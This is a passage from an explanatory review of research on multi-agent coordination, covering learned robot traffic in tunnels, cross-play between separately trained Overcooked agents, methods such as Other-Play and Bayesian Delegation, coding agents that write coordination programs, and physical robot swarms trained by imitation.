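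Finally, Aina and Ha added robots to the training one at a time. The first two learned together, and each newcomer then learned from scratch while the earlier robots' policies stayed frozen, so its partners' behaviour no longer changed. The table compares the complete method with four others by the number of pellets delivered per episode. MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO) and MADDPG both use information about the whole team during training.

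| Robots | Complete method | Separate Q-learners | Separate A2C learners | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 53 | 43 | 33 |
| 2 | 87 | 63 | 69 | 99 | 33 |
| 3 | 102 | 99 | 79 | 92 | 17 |
| 4 | 115 | 73 | 49 | 57 | 28 |
| 5 | 114 | 79 | 22 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 | 105 | 43 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 7 | 109 | 32 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 110 | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

(A2C is another standard learning algorithm.) Two further methods, which learned the joint actions of the team, delivered nothing with seven or eight robots.

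Small differences in this table mean little. A lone robot has nobody to coordinate with, yet it made between 32 and 53 deliveries depending on the method, so differences of that size may only reflect how well a robot learned to fetch pellets. Aina and Ha also give no error bars, although they ran each set-up several times. With three robots, the complete method and the separate Q-learners did about equally well. The difference with eight robots, 110 deliveries against 35 or fewer, is far too large to dismiss this way.

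The complete method keeps extra robots from blocking the tunnel, but total output stopped growing at four robots. Four robots delivered about 29 pellets each, and eight delivered about 14 each. The overall speed-up over one robot was 2.5 with four and 2.4 with eight.

Traffic patterns in the same tunnel also differed between training methods. When training used the whole team's actions, usually two robots worked while the others waited, and a queue often built up at home. Separate learners more often formed two streams, one going in and one coming out. This is further evidence that layout alone does not determine how agents share a workspace.

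### Idle robots and latecomers

When five robots were trained one at a time, three worked while two rested. Aina and Ha interpret the resting as a learned strategy for preventing jams, similar to the idleness that Aguilar and colleagues found in fire ants. Another possible explanation is that by the time the last robot began to learn, its partners were already carrying nearly as many pellets as the tunnel allowed, which left little for it to do.

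The shared reward makes this more plausible, because a robot waiting at home receives the bonus for its partners' deliveries and avoids collision penalties. The earlier robots can no longer learn to make room, so only the newcomer can adjust, and staying at home may be the easiest adjustment to learn.

But a robot that rests also gives up the points it would earn by walking. A lone robot needs about 109 steps for each delivery, and with Aina and Ha's weights a step in the right direction earns half a point. The walking in one round trip is therefore worth up to about 50 points, compared with 30 for the pickup and delivery together. Staying at home makes sense for a newcomer only if it can't get through or if its trips would lose the team more points than they earn, so crowding has to be part of the explanation.

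Aina and Ha's Lorenz curves for the deliveries show that teams of four and five shared the work unequally even when all the robots learned at the same time, so joining late can't be the whole cause. The shares were more unequal when the robots learned one at a time, so the order of training probably contributed. Teams of three shared the work equally under both kinds of training. If the third robot also joined late, it did its full share because the tunnel still had room.

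A robot may deliver less because it has learned to rest or because it is stuck behind others, which could still happen when five robots learned together. The team of four gives clearer evidence of learned resting, because the digital traces mostly kept it from getting stuck. On this evidence, crowding explains why some robots rest, while the order of training may explain how many do and which ones.

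Removing a working robot would be a stronger test. An idle robot that had learned to respond to how crowded the tunnel was should start working, as the idle fire ants did after Aguilar and colleagues removed the busiest ones. One that had learned only to stand still beside those particular partners would stay idle. Forcing the idle robots to work would test the claim that resting prevents jams. Aina and Ha report neither test.

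### Density, distance and team size

In Aina and Ha's comparison, a larger team always means a more crowded tunnel. Yamaguchi separated team size from crowding by varying both the density of agents and the size of the floor. Teams of 2 to 288 agents moved on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 squares, filling between 1/32 and 1/2 of the squares. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations, with 50 training runs for each. All the agents had to reach a single goal, so there were no stations or subtasks. The agents were copies of one Q-learning network with identity labels.

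Yamaguchi measured success as the share of test games in which every agent reached the goal, and based a second measure, stability, on how much the network's prediction errors varied during training. Success and stability were both high on small, sparse grids. In an intermediate range, agents learned to coordinate, lost the ability and regained it. On large or dense grids, success was close to zero, a condition Yamaguchi calls jammed or disordered. On medium and large grids, density multiplied by the success rate peaked at intermediate densities and then dropped sharply. Output follows a similar pattern in models where crowding eventually outweighs the benefit of extra workers.

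Blocking need not be the cause, because getting every agent to the goal is harder for large teams even when no agent is in the way. Suppose each agent arrives with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. At the lowest density, the smallest grid holds 2 agents, which would both arrive in 90% of games, and the largest holds 32, which would all arrive in only 19%. In training, a game also ended once the team had collected 80% of the maximum reward. If the same rule applied in the tests, a large team's game could end while its last few members were still on the way and be counted as a failure.

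Two of Yamaguchi's examples suggest that distance matters as well. On a 16-by-16 grid (density 1/16), 16 agents quickly learned to coordinate, while on a 24-by-24 grid (density 1/32), 18 agents repeatedly gained and lost coordination. The second team had twice as much room per agent, but it also had further to go, which makes the goal harder to find by trial and error. Mieczkowski and colleagues' cooks had similar trouble in larger kitchens.

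Yamaguchi compares the boundaries between the three conditions to phase transitions, such as water freezing. But Yamaguchi draws these boundaries by taking the 60th percentile of each measure as a reference point and classing the combinations closest to it as fragile. This method would produce a middle band in almost any gradual decline. The results are good evidence that coordination gets harder as floors and teams grow, but weaker evidence that it breaks down at a sharp threshold.

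Yamaguchi removed the identity labels in 25 runs on each of the two smaller grids. Success then no longer varied with density, and the stable, coordinated condition disappeared. The agents all had the same goal, so the labels could not have been dividing subtasks among them. But a label can make two otherwise identical agents act differently when they meet, as it did in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where agents had to swap ends on a narrow bridge.

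## Experiments with agents that never trained together

Agents that train together can adapt to each other's habits. Cross-play removes this advantage by pairing agents that never trained together. Until recently, cross-play scores usually collapsed in kitchens with several workable strategies. In 2026, programs written by language models kept most of their score with unfamiliar partners, but much of the difficulty in those tests was communicating a hidden recipe, which is a different problem from sharing work or space.

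### Why separate training runs clash

In the role game, where two cooks score only if they choose different jobs, every training run ends in one of two conventions: the first cook takes onions, or the first cook takes dishes. Suppose a run reaches the first convention with probability r. If a tester pairs the first cook from one run with the second cook from another, the two fit together with probability

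r² + (1 − r)²

With r = ½ this is also ½. The average score therefore falls from 1 in self-play to ½ in cross-play, even though every cook has learned its job perfectly. Half of the pairings always succeed and the rest always fail. Longer training doesn't help, since it only makes each convention firmer. If a job involves three independent choices, such as who fetches onions, which way to walk round a ring and who backs out of an aisle, only one pairing in eight agrees on all of them.

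Agents' scores with new partners can also collapse when no conventions clash. Gessler and colleagues show this in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so the second player can always work out which animal it was. Ten pairs that trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each second player had learned only the bulbs lit by its own partner's favourite buttons. A second player that trained with a partner pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

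The researchers then tested how much of the loss in the original Overcooked kitchens came from this kind of unfamiliarity. They had agents from ten training runs play together, saved every tenth position from those games, and used the saved positions as starting points for more self-play. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still practised only with itself, but it now started from positions that agents from different runs had reached together.

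| Layout | Gap between self-play and cross-play, ordinary training | Gap with added starting positions | Cross-play score with added positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier losses came from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination between strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where nearly all of the loss disappeared. The barrier in that kitchen fixes the roles and prevents collisions. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained, about a quarter of the self-play score. Gessler and colleagues suggest that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so a real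 clash of conventions may explain some of the remaining gap.

The agents in this experiment were also no longer completely unfamiliar with one another, because all ten drew their starting positions from one pool, which included positions from games between the same agents that later met in the test.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a change to self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions. Their method, Other-Play, uses symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping two equivalent ingredients. During training, it randomly swaps these labels for one player but not the other. A convention that depends on the labels then works only some of the time, so training favours conventions that work whichever labels are used.

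In the role game, suppose the method exchanges "onion" and "dish" for the second cook half of the time. If the cooks choose onions with probabilities p and q, the expected score is

½[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½

The score is the same whatever the cooks do, so they learn nothing from Other-Play. Other-Play helps when there is a safe alternative. Suppose the cooks can also both wash up, which always scores 0.7. Self-play still trains them to divide the jobs, which scores 1 with a training partner and ½ on average with a stranger. Other-Play trains them to wash up, which scores 0.7 with anyone who trained the same way. The method therefore gives up part of the maximum score so that agents who trained separately with it can work together.

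Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Their agents scored higher than self-play agents both with independently trained partners and with people. The method is harder to apply in a kitchen because the designer has to list the symmetries in advance, and these differ between layouts. Gessler and colleagues applied it by swapping only the ingredients, which doesn't address clashes over roles or right of way.

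Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many different partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. Partners from different runs may pass each other on different sides, and the unfinished versions are clumsy in various ways. Because the frozen partners can't learn, only the new agent adapts.

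The agent did much better when its training partners varied in skill. In 540-step games with a model of human play, it made 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained partners. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so the agent must have done nearly all the work itself. Some of its success with unfamiliar partners may therefore come from its ability to make deliveries alone.

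In an online study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with a model of human play, and participants preferred it. It also moved more often than the other agents, on about 35% of steps, which Strouse and colleagues interpreted as a sign of fewer collisions. This evidence is indirect, because an agent that walks back and forth without getting anywhere also moves often. But one participant reported that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

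### Inferring what a partner is doing

Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play prepare an agent before it meets a partner. Bayesian Delegation, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Too many cooks*, works out during the game what the partner is doing. It needs no training games, but its designers supply the list of subtasks and the conditions under which each can start. Each agent then repeats four steps:

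1. It lists every assignment of cooks to the subtasks that can start now. Two cooks and two subtasks give four assignments, including two in which both cooks work on the same subtask.
2. It gives each assignment a starting probability, which is higher if the cooks could finish those subtasks sooner.
3. It watches how everyone moves, and raises the probability of the assignments that would make those moves sensible.
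4. It picks the most probable assignment and plans its own next move accordingly.

In the third step, the agent treats the probability that a cook on a given subtask makes move a as proportional to

exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of the move for completing that subtask, and β is how reliably the agent expects others to choose good moves. With β = 0, it assumes they move at random, so it learns nothing from watching them.

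Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be fetching a dish or an onion. The partner steps towards the dishes, which it would do 60% of the time if it wanted a dish and 20% of the time if it wanted an onion. The agent now thinks there is a 75% chance that its partner is fetching a dish. A second such step raises this to 90%, so the agent goes for an onion. It also judges its own past moves as an outsider would, ignoring what it intended, so two agents that watch the same game tend to reach the same conclusion about who is doing what.

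If the partner seems to be on a different subtask, the agent predicts the partner's route and plans around it. If the two are on the same subtask, the agent plans for both as though it controlled them, then carries out its own part. The cooks passed food across a counter this way, without a rule requiring it.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with simpler versions of the same agent in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. They also counted "shuffles", moves that undo the previous move, such as a step right after a step left. Two cooks who keep sidestepping the same way in an aisle are in a livelock, which produces many shuffles but no collisions.

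| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Shuffles, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.0 |
| Keeps its starting beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.6 |
| Starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.3 |
| Never joins a partner's subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
| Ignores the partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

With two cooks, most of the advantage came from sensible starting beliefs, since an agent that never changed them took only about two more steps. Watching the partner mattered more when the steps of a recipe could be done in several orders. In a kitchen split by a full divider, cooks making a salad had to agree whether to plate the lettuce first, plate the tomato first, or combine the two before plating. Agents that didn't learn from each other's moves often each held an item the other needed, and neither put its item down.

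Adding a third cook brought almost no gain even with Bayesian Delegation, and it slowed three of the four simpler agents. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need norms, conventions or hierarchies as well.

The method also worked with other kinds of agent. Two agents that ignored each other took 71 steps, but when one of them was paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent, the pair took 59. But averaged over all unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps, hardly fewer than the 48.8 taken by the version with equal starting probabilities. All of these agents had the same list of subtasks and the same kind of planner, so they had much more in common than two neural networks from separate runs.

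### When only one cook knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that agents could not learn to coordinate with unfamiliar partners just by experiencing more situations. The game has several ingredients, and a display that shows the current recipe is visible only to nearby cooks. In the test layouts, a correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the cook who sees the display has to tell the partner the recipe.

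There are three kinds of layout, each with a simple and a more complex version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can give up 5 points to press a button that shows the partner the recipe. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, and the cooks must work out the meaning of each other's signals from whether deliveries succeed. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot, which shows the partner what to add.

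Agents trained by self-play invented private codes, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simple Test-Time layout, they scored 145 with their training partners but −81 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they had not trained with. A score of −81 means about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. Blocking cannot explain a negative score, because two cooks deadlocked for the whole game would score 0, so these losses come mainly from misunderstood signals. Adding starting positions raised the cross-play score only to −55, which suggests that unfamiliar situations were not the main problem in this layout. The mix of causes varies between layouts, however, since the same change raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in the simple Demo Cook layout.

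Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play did little better. Neither exceeded 62 in cross-play on any of the six layouts, although Gessler and colleagues note that their Fictitious Co-Play population was fairly small. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms that adapt to a partner during play.

### Programs that coding agents write

The largest improvement since then came from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. "Zero-shot" means the partners have not practiced together. Each coding agent had two hours to write a program that controls both cooks. The program gives each cook its own memory and lets each cook use only what that cook can see. No language model takes part in the game.

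The coding agents received the game's rules but no strategies, and they could not go online or read the simulator's source code. They could test a program only in self-play or against substitute partners they wrote. But they were told to aim for a high score with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. Each model wrote six programs for each layout in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions, and each pairing played 1,024 games. Although the language model's weights never changed, the programs count as learned policies here because they improved through trial and error and no person wrote the rules the cooks follow.

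The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. The third column gives the best cross-play score that Chirra and colleagues list for any earlier method.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 207 / 174 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
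| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 185 / 162 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 149 / 129 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 133 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 180 / 155 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 202 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

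On Demo Cook Simple, three of the four models scored between 191 and 197 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 36 for ordinary self-play training. In the Grounded layouts, the programs scored less in self-play than the trained networks. One would expect this if the programs lose points by pressing the button instead of relying on a private code without a penalty.

Claude Opus 5 still lost 89 points on Test-Time Wide and GPT-6 Astra lost 37, while Claude Fable 5.1 lost 28 on Grounded Ring. The Test-Time layouts are harder for strangers because two programs that each work well may use incompatible signals. While working on Test-Time Simple, Claude Fable 5.1 logged that some substitute partners could not read its signals. It added a rule for switching to another signal, but remained incompatible with one kind of partner, which signalled by the number of items on the counter.

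### What made the programs compatible

The instructions partly caused this result. When Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models scored higher in self-play, but their scores dropped more in cross-play. A more capable model can therefore also write a more specialised private convention if the task rewards it.

Cross-play scores also depended on the strength of the model and whether it could test its programs. On Demo Cook Simple, GPT-6 Astra scored 151 in cross-play with programs it wrote in one attempt and 191 with programs it had tested and revised. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 56 and 85. Across three models and ten games, revised programs beat single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. GPT-6 Astra on Test-Time Wide was an exception. Revision using feedback from self-play raised its self-play score from 190 to 214, but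 its cross-play score went from 185 to 177, a difference within the margin of error.

These findings help explain a contrary result in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). The study tested mostly older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine small coordination games, one of which tests only who goes first in a narrow tunnel. Some models wrote a program in a single attempt, and others chose each move directly. Programs from separate attempts often used incompatible strategies, and the two models that chose moves directly in every game had high failure rates in seven of the nine.

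In one game, a player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal to a partner with a light or give up 5 points to show the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points, so showing the animal guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. Its rate of showing the animal fell from about 75% to 5%, and it began turning the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

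Newer models don't reliably avoid this mistake when they choose moves directly. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's tested programs scored well with strangers in every OvercookedV2 layout, so the ability to coordinate depends on both the model and how it produces a policy. Hayler and colleagues also found that agents did better in a range of games when given a shared written statement of general coordination principles.

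Another possible explanation for the coding agents' success is that the models remembered the published benchmark. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about OvercookedV2, the Claude models named all six layouts and GPT-6 Astra named none, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new, more open-ended kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In cross-play, coding agents scored 45 to 69 on Block Grid and 59 to 77 on Pipeline Cook, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play training. In self-play on Block Grid, the trained networks scored 90, compared with 76 for the best coding agent.

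Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but shared habits may explain part of them. Six programs written by one language model may work together because that model tends to make the same choices. Programs by different models were also compatible, most of all those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. But models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so they may share habits too. Chirra and colleagues point out that people who coordinate with strangers also rely on shared background knowledge.

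Chirra and colleagues did not test the kitchen programs with people. Their closest evidence comes from Hanabi, where they paired programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 with a bot that follows conventions published by human players. The programs scored 14.9 out of 25 with this bot, and 20.3 when the model had read a description of the conventions before writing them. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 5.6. Partners can thus avoid a clash by agreeing on a convention in words, without training together. The programs were weaker than trained networks in ordinary Hanabi self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because explicit rules for drawing inferences from a long history of play are hard to write.

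### How the programs divide work and give way

The six original layouts provide limited evidence about roles and collisions. In Demo Cook Simple, for example, one room has the recipe display and ingredients and the other has the plates and the serving point, so the layout largely fixes who does what. A Claude Opus 5 program for this kitchen gives both cooks the same decision rule, and each cook's role depends on which room it is in. The new layouts leave more decisions to the cooks, and the programs for them contain explicit rules for sharing work and space.

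A GPT-6 Astra program for Pipeline Cook treats the ingredients in a partner's hands as already on their way to the pot. For each ingredient, it calculates

still to fetch = max(missing from the pot − carried by the partner, 0)

The cook counts an onion its partner is carrying towards what the pot needs, so it fetches one more if the pot lacks two and stops gathering if the pot lacks one. It no longer counts the partner's onion if it hasn't seen the partner for 20 steps, so a partner who leaves with an onion doesn't delay the soup indefinitely.

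The same program decides right of way by load. A finished dish counts for 4 points, a raw ingredient for 2 and an empty plate for 1. When the cooks obstruct each other at close range, the one with fewer points gives way, much as unladen leaf-cutting ants do for ants carrying leaves. If the points are equal, the cook in the second starting position gives way. The cook that gives way heads for a side bay and normally stays out of the way for four to six steps, chosen at random.

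An unfamiliar partner may rank right of way differently, so that both cooks keep moving forward. But the program also counts how long a conflict lasts, and after more than three steps it gives way regardless of the ranking, without needing the partner's agreement. If both cooks back out together, the random waiting time makes it likely that one returns first.

Other programs also combine an assumption about the partner with a time limit. In Demo Cook Wide, a GPT-6 Astra program waits when the pot needs one more ingredient and the partner is carrying one. If nothing has changed after six steps, it fetches the ingredient itself. A Claude Fable 5.1 program for Test-Time Wide can change the division of work during the game. If the cook has never received a usable signal, it leaves a plate on a shared counter for the partner who knows the recipe to fill with the right soup and hand back.

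These excerpts show that the programs contain rules for avoiding duplicated work and deadlock, but not how much each rule contributes. Chirra and colleagues chose the excerpts as illustrations and report no scores with the rules removed. For the new kitchens, they report total points but not the number of blocked moves or the time lost to waiting.

### Identical language models that choose the same target

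Language models can also control agents directly by choosing each move during the game. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of identical models that act at the same moment and cannot communicate. In one test, two agents had ten steps to collect eight objects. Each agent got the object it chose unless both chose the same one, in which case neither got it.

Identical models tended to pick the same obvious object, collide, and then change their choice in the same way. With no randomness in their output, they never finished. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" in the prompt did not help, because the names didn't assign objects to either model. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training can attach a different job to each identity label.

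Yuan and colleagues calculate how often two agents can avoid each other if both choose from the same probabilities. With eight objects left, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. The best possible chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

The last factor is the role game again, with two agents, two objects and ten steps. Two agents that picked uniformly at random from the remaining objects would finish in time about 98% of the time. In the full comparison, where the models' output included some randomness, agents that only reasoned about the best next action finished 41% of the time. Being identical would not have prevented them from finishing, so their failure comes mainly from strong shared preferences.

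Random choice fails in a second version of the test, where both agents have to select the same object. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose instructions that make each agent decide whether a task calls for splitting up, joining in or taking turns. The agent then works out one division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that matches its label. These agents finished 99% of the time when they had to split up and 100% when they had to choose the same object. Agents that tried to predict each other finished 73% and 87% of the time, respectively.

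In Overcooked, where each station had room for one cook at a time, the same instructions raised output from 2.4 dishes per game to 3.7, and prediction alone raised it to 3.1. Relative to the simple agents at each difficulty level, agents that combined prediction with considering their labels and the task's requirements scored 1.66, against 1.67 for agents with the new instructions. The improvement in Overcooked therefore seems to come from considering which agent is responsible for which part of the job, whether or not an agent also predicts its partner. All the agents in the main tests were copies of one model with identical instructions, so they shared a way to derive a convention. An unfamiliar agent with different instructions might not follow that convention.

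### Specialists who refuse other work

A clear division of labour can also hurt a team that forms without prior agreement. In simulations by Panny and colleagues, each rule-following cook has four traits, one of which determines whether it refuses work outside its speciality. When every cook refused such work, the team completed significantly fewer meals. Refusal was also the main cause of unequal workloads, because a cook who would only grill stood idle while others needed help. The cooks worked mostly with others of the same speciality, forming separate clusters.

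The loss was smaller when the specialists approached other cooks and preferred to start unclaimed tasks, because they found suitable work earlier. But teams cooked steak faster when communication carried a high penalty, because a low penalty drew in more cooks than were useful.

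## Experiments with physical robots

When two cooks collide in Overcooked-AI, the program puts them back on their squares and they lose one step. Physical robots can stay wedged together, and if their wheels slip as they push against each other, their position estimates become wrong. They also can't complete thousands of practice runs overnight. Researchers have therefore left only part of the behaviour to learning. Some give the robots ready-made skills and let them learn when to use each one, while others drive a robot by hand and train a network to copy the driver.

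### Early robots that learned to yield

Matarić (1997) programmed four mobile robots to search for pucks, pick them up and carry them home, but had them learn when to yield to a nearby robot and when to tell others where the pucks were. A robot that learns only from its own reward has little reason to do either, since waiting delays its next puck or loses it. Matarić pointed out in the magazine Discover that if every robot behaves this way, none gets through.

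Each robot therefore broadcast its current behaviour and reward to any robot close by. When one robot waited and the other got through, the second shared its reward with the first. In over 90% of trials all four robots learned both rules, after 20 to 25 minutes on average, and the group then collected its pucks faster. Noise in the sensors and motors kept pairs of robots from waiting for each other indefinitely.

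In a second experiment, two six-legged robots learned to push a box that was too large for one robot. They pooled their sensor readings by radio and took turns choosing a move for both. One became a left-pusher and the other a right-pusher, depending on which side of the box each was on. Amir and colleagues' simulated agents with range sensors also got their roles from their positions. But the robots also chose moves for each other, which the cooks in the kitchen cannot do.

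### Robots that adjust how often they enter a tunnel

In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022) tested robots that worked without radio communication. They modified the digging robots that Aguilar and colleagues had programmed with fixed rules, and let three of them change their own behaviour as they worked. The robots carried magnetic pellets out of a tunnel one and a half robot lengths wide. Each time the robots delivered another 300 grams, the researchers lengthened the tunnel by moving the remaining pellets back one robot length.

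Two probabilities governed each robot. One was its chance of entering the tunnel instead of resting for a minute, which started at 100%. The other was its chance of giving up and going home when it ran into another robot on the way in. With L as the tunnel's length in robot lengths, the chance of giving up was

0.6 / √L

After each trip, the robot's chance of entering rose if it had brought pellets home and fell if it hadn't. The size of the change was

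η(1 − 1/L)²

where η is a constant. Each rest also raised the chance slightly, so that no robot stayed out for good.

| Tunnel length (robot lengths) | Chance of giving up at a meeting | Change in the chance of entering after a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | none |
| 4 | 30% | 0.56η |
| 9 | 20% | 0.79η |

In a short tunnel, robots often turned back when they met, but a failed trip hardly affected whether they went in again. In a long tunnel, they mostly tried to clear the jam where they were, because turning back would waste a long journey, and more of them stayed at home after a failed trip. The learning rule depends on collisions, as in the paper's title, but also on whether a trip succeeded and on the tunnel's length, which each robot estimated from its wheel rotations.

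The rule does not distinguish between robots, but it can still split them into busy and idle ones, as a similar rule did in Aguilar and colleagues' single-lane ant model.

The researchers ran three trials of three hours with this adaptive rule and three with each of two fixed rules. Robots always entered under both fixed rules, but they never gave up under the active rule and gave up at 80% of meetings under the reversal rule. Robots dug at similar rates under all three rules at first, but the adaptive robots pulled ahead as the tunnel lengthened, and they delivered the most in every trial. They spent about 5% of their time in contact with one another, compared with more than 15% under the fixed rules.

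The adaptive robots also shared the work less equally. The Gini coefficient for trips into the tunnel was about 0.3, compared with 0.06 under the reversal rule. For three robots, the coefficient would be 0.3 if they made 10%, 35% and 55% of the trips, and its maximum is 0.67.

It is less clear that the unequal workload caused the higher output. The adaptive robots also gave up less often as the tunnel grew, while the reversal robots' rate of giving up stayed at 80%. This difference may explain some of the advantage, because the researchers' simulations had shown that long tunnels call for a low rate. Preliminary trials of a simpler rule, which changed the chance of entering by a constant amount, do suggest that the unequal workload helped. Robots using that rule also shared the work unequally, and they outperformed the reversal robots in tunnels about ten robot lengths long but not in those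 shorter than four.

A comparison with the third robot switched off would have helped. Jams of three took far longer to clear than meetings of two, so the robots may mainly have learned that a long tunnel has room for two of them. That would still be useful, since the researchers had not programmed it in. But these robots learned much less than the simulated ones that Aina and Ha later trained in a similar tunnel, because the simulated robots had to learn every move. Here the researchers wrote the skills and chose the formulas, and the robots learned only the probabilities from experience.

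### Up to 40 robots copying one driver

In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) left more to learning and used far more robots. Up to 40 small wheeled robots, each about 14 centimetres wide, cleared 28 blocks from a walled area 3.5 metres square by pushing them towards a hole in the middle. The robots had no radio contact, no map and no central controller. Each used images from its front camera to compute its speed and direction five times a second on a small onboard computer.

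All the robots ran copies of one policy, trained by behaviour cloning to imitate a practised operator driving a single robot with a joystick. The policy took the last few camera images as input. No operator can drive 40 robots at once, so the researchers wanted to know whether examples from one driven robot could teach a whole group to keep out of each other's way.

The researchers compared policies trained on 20,000 examples each, about an hour of driving. Each training set included 6,000 examples from a robot working alone and 2,000 from a robot getting out of trouble, such as being stuck against a wall. The other 12,000 came from a robot driven among nine others. For one policy, those nine were parked. For another, they were moving, controlled by the policy already trained with parked robots. For a third, half of the 12,000 examples came from each of these two setups.

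In a group of ten robots, the parked-data policy cleared blocks faster than the moving-data policy (p = 0.027, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the policies were equally good). The mixed policy came in between. This order is surprising, since the finished policy has to work among moving robots. Robots with the moving-data policy often failed to avoid their neighbours, and once a few were stuck, the jam spread. By the end of a run they had travelled 8.0 metres on average, compared with 10.5 for the others.

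Each score is the average of only three runs, so this result alone would be weak evidence. The runs also appear to be repeated deployments of one trained network, in which case the test doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The researchers then collected a second set of examples in which the operator watched only the live picture from the robot's camera. The parked-data policy did better again (p = 0.005). It also did at least as well as the mixed policy in a different task, in which three or six robots sorted red and yellow blocks into separate corners. These additional results strengthen the evidence for the finding, though only for one laboratory's robots.

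#### Why parked robots made better training data

Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that moving robots make the examples noisier. Steering around a parked robot is almost always the right response, but the response to a moving one depends on where it is going. Two nearly identical images can therefore come with opposite commands, and a network trained on both may output a command in between.

Some of the results fit this explanation. When the researchers also trained the network to predict what its camera images would show next, the moving-data policy improved and the parked-data policy got worse. This suggests that the moving examples contained useful information about where other robots were heading, which the network did not learn from copying alone.

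The noise explanation is harder to reconcile with the effect of tripling the number of examples. Random noise averages out as examples accumulate, so the moving-data policy should have improved a lot, but it improved little. If noise is the cause, it is probably the kind that more data can't remove, because the images leave out something that the right command depends on. But the operator's wider view of the workspace can't be the main cause, because restricting the operator to the camera picture improved every policy but left the gap in place.

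Another possibility is that the operator learned to rely on the other robots to move aside. These ran a policy that steered around obstacles, so the operator could often keep driving. A network that copied this would work well among robots that give way and badly among nine copies of itself. This would explain the failures to avoid neighbours, but the published results don't test it. Comparing how often the operator gave way to parked robots and to moving ones would be a first step towards testing it.

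The operator may also have given the group a convention by driving clockwise around the workspace when collecting the examples of a robot working alone. If the network picked up this habit, every robot would have gone the same way round without the group having to settle on a direction. Robots trained on examples from an operator who drove anticlockwise might run into this group, much as the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues ran into people in the ring-shaped kitchen.

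#### More robots than the workspace could use

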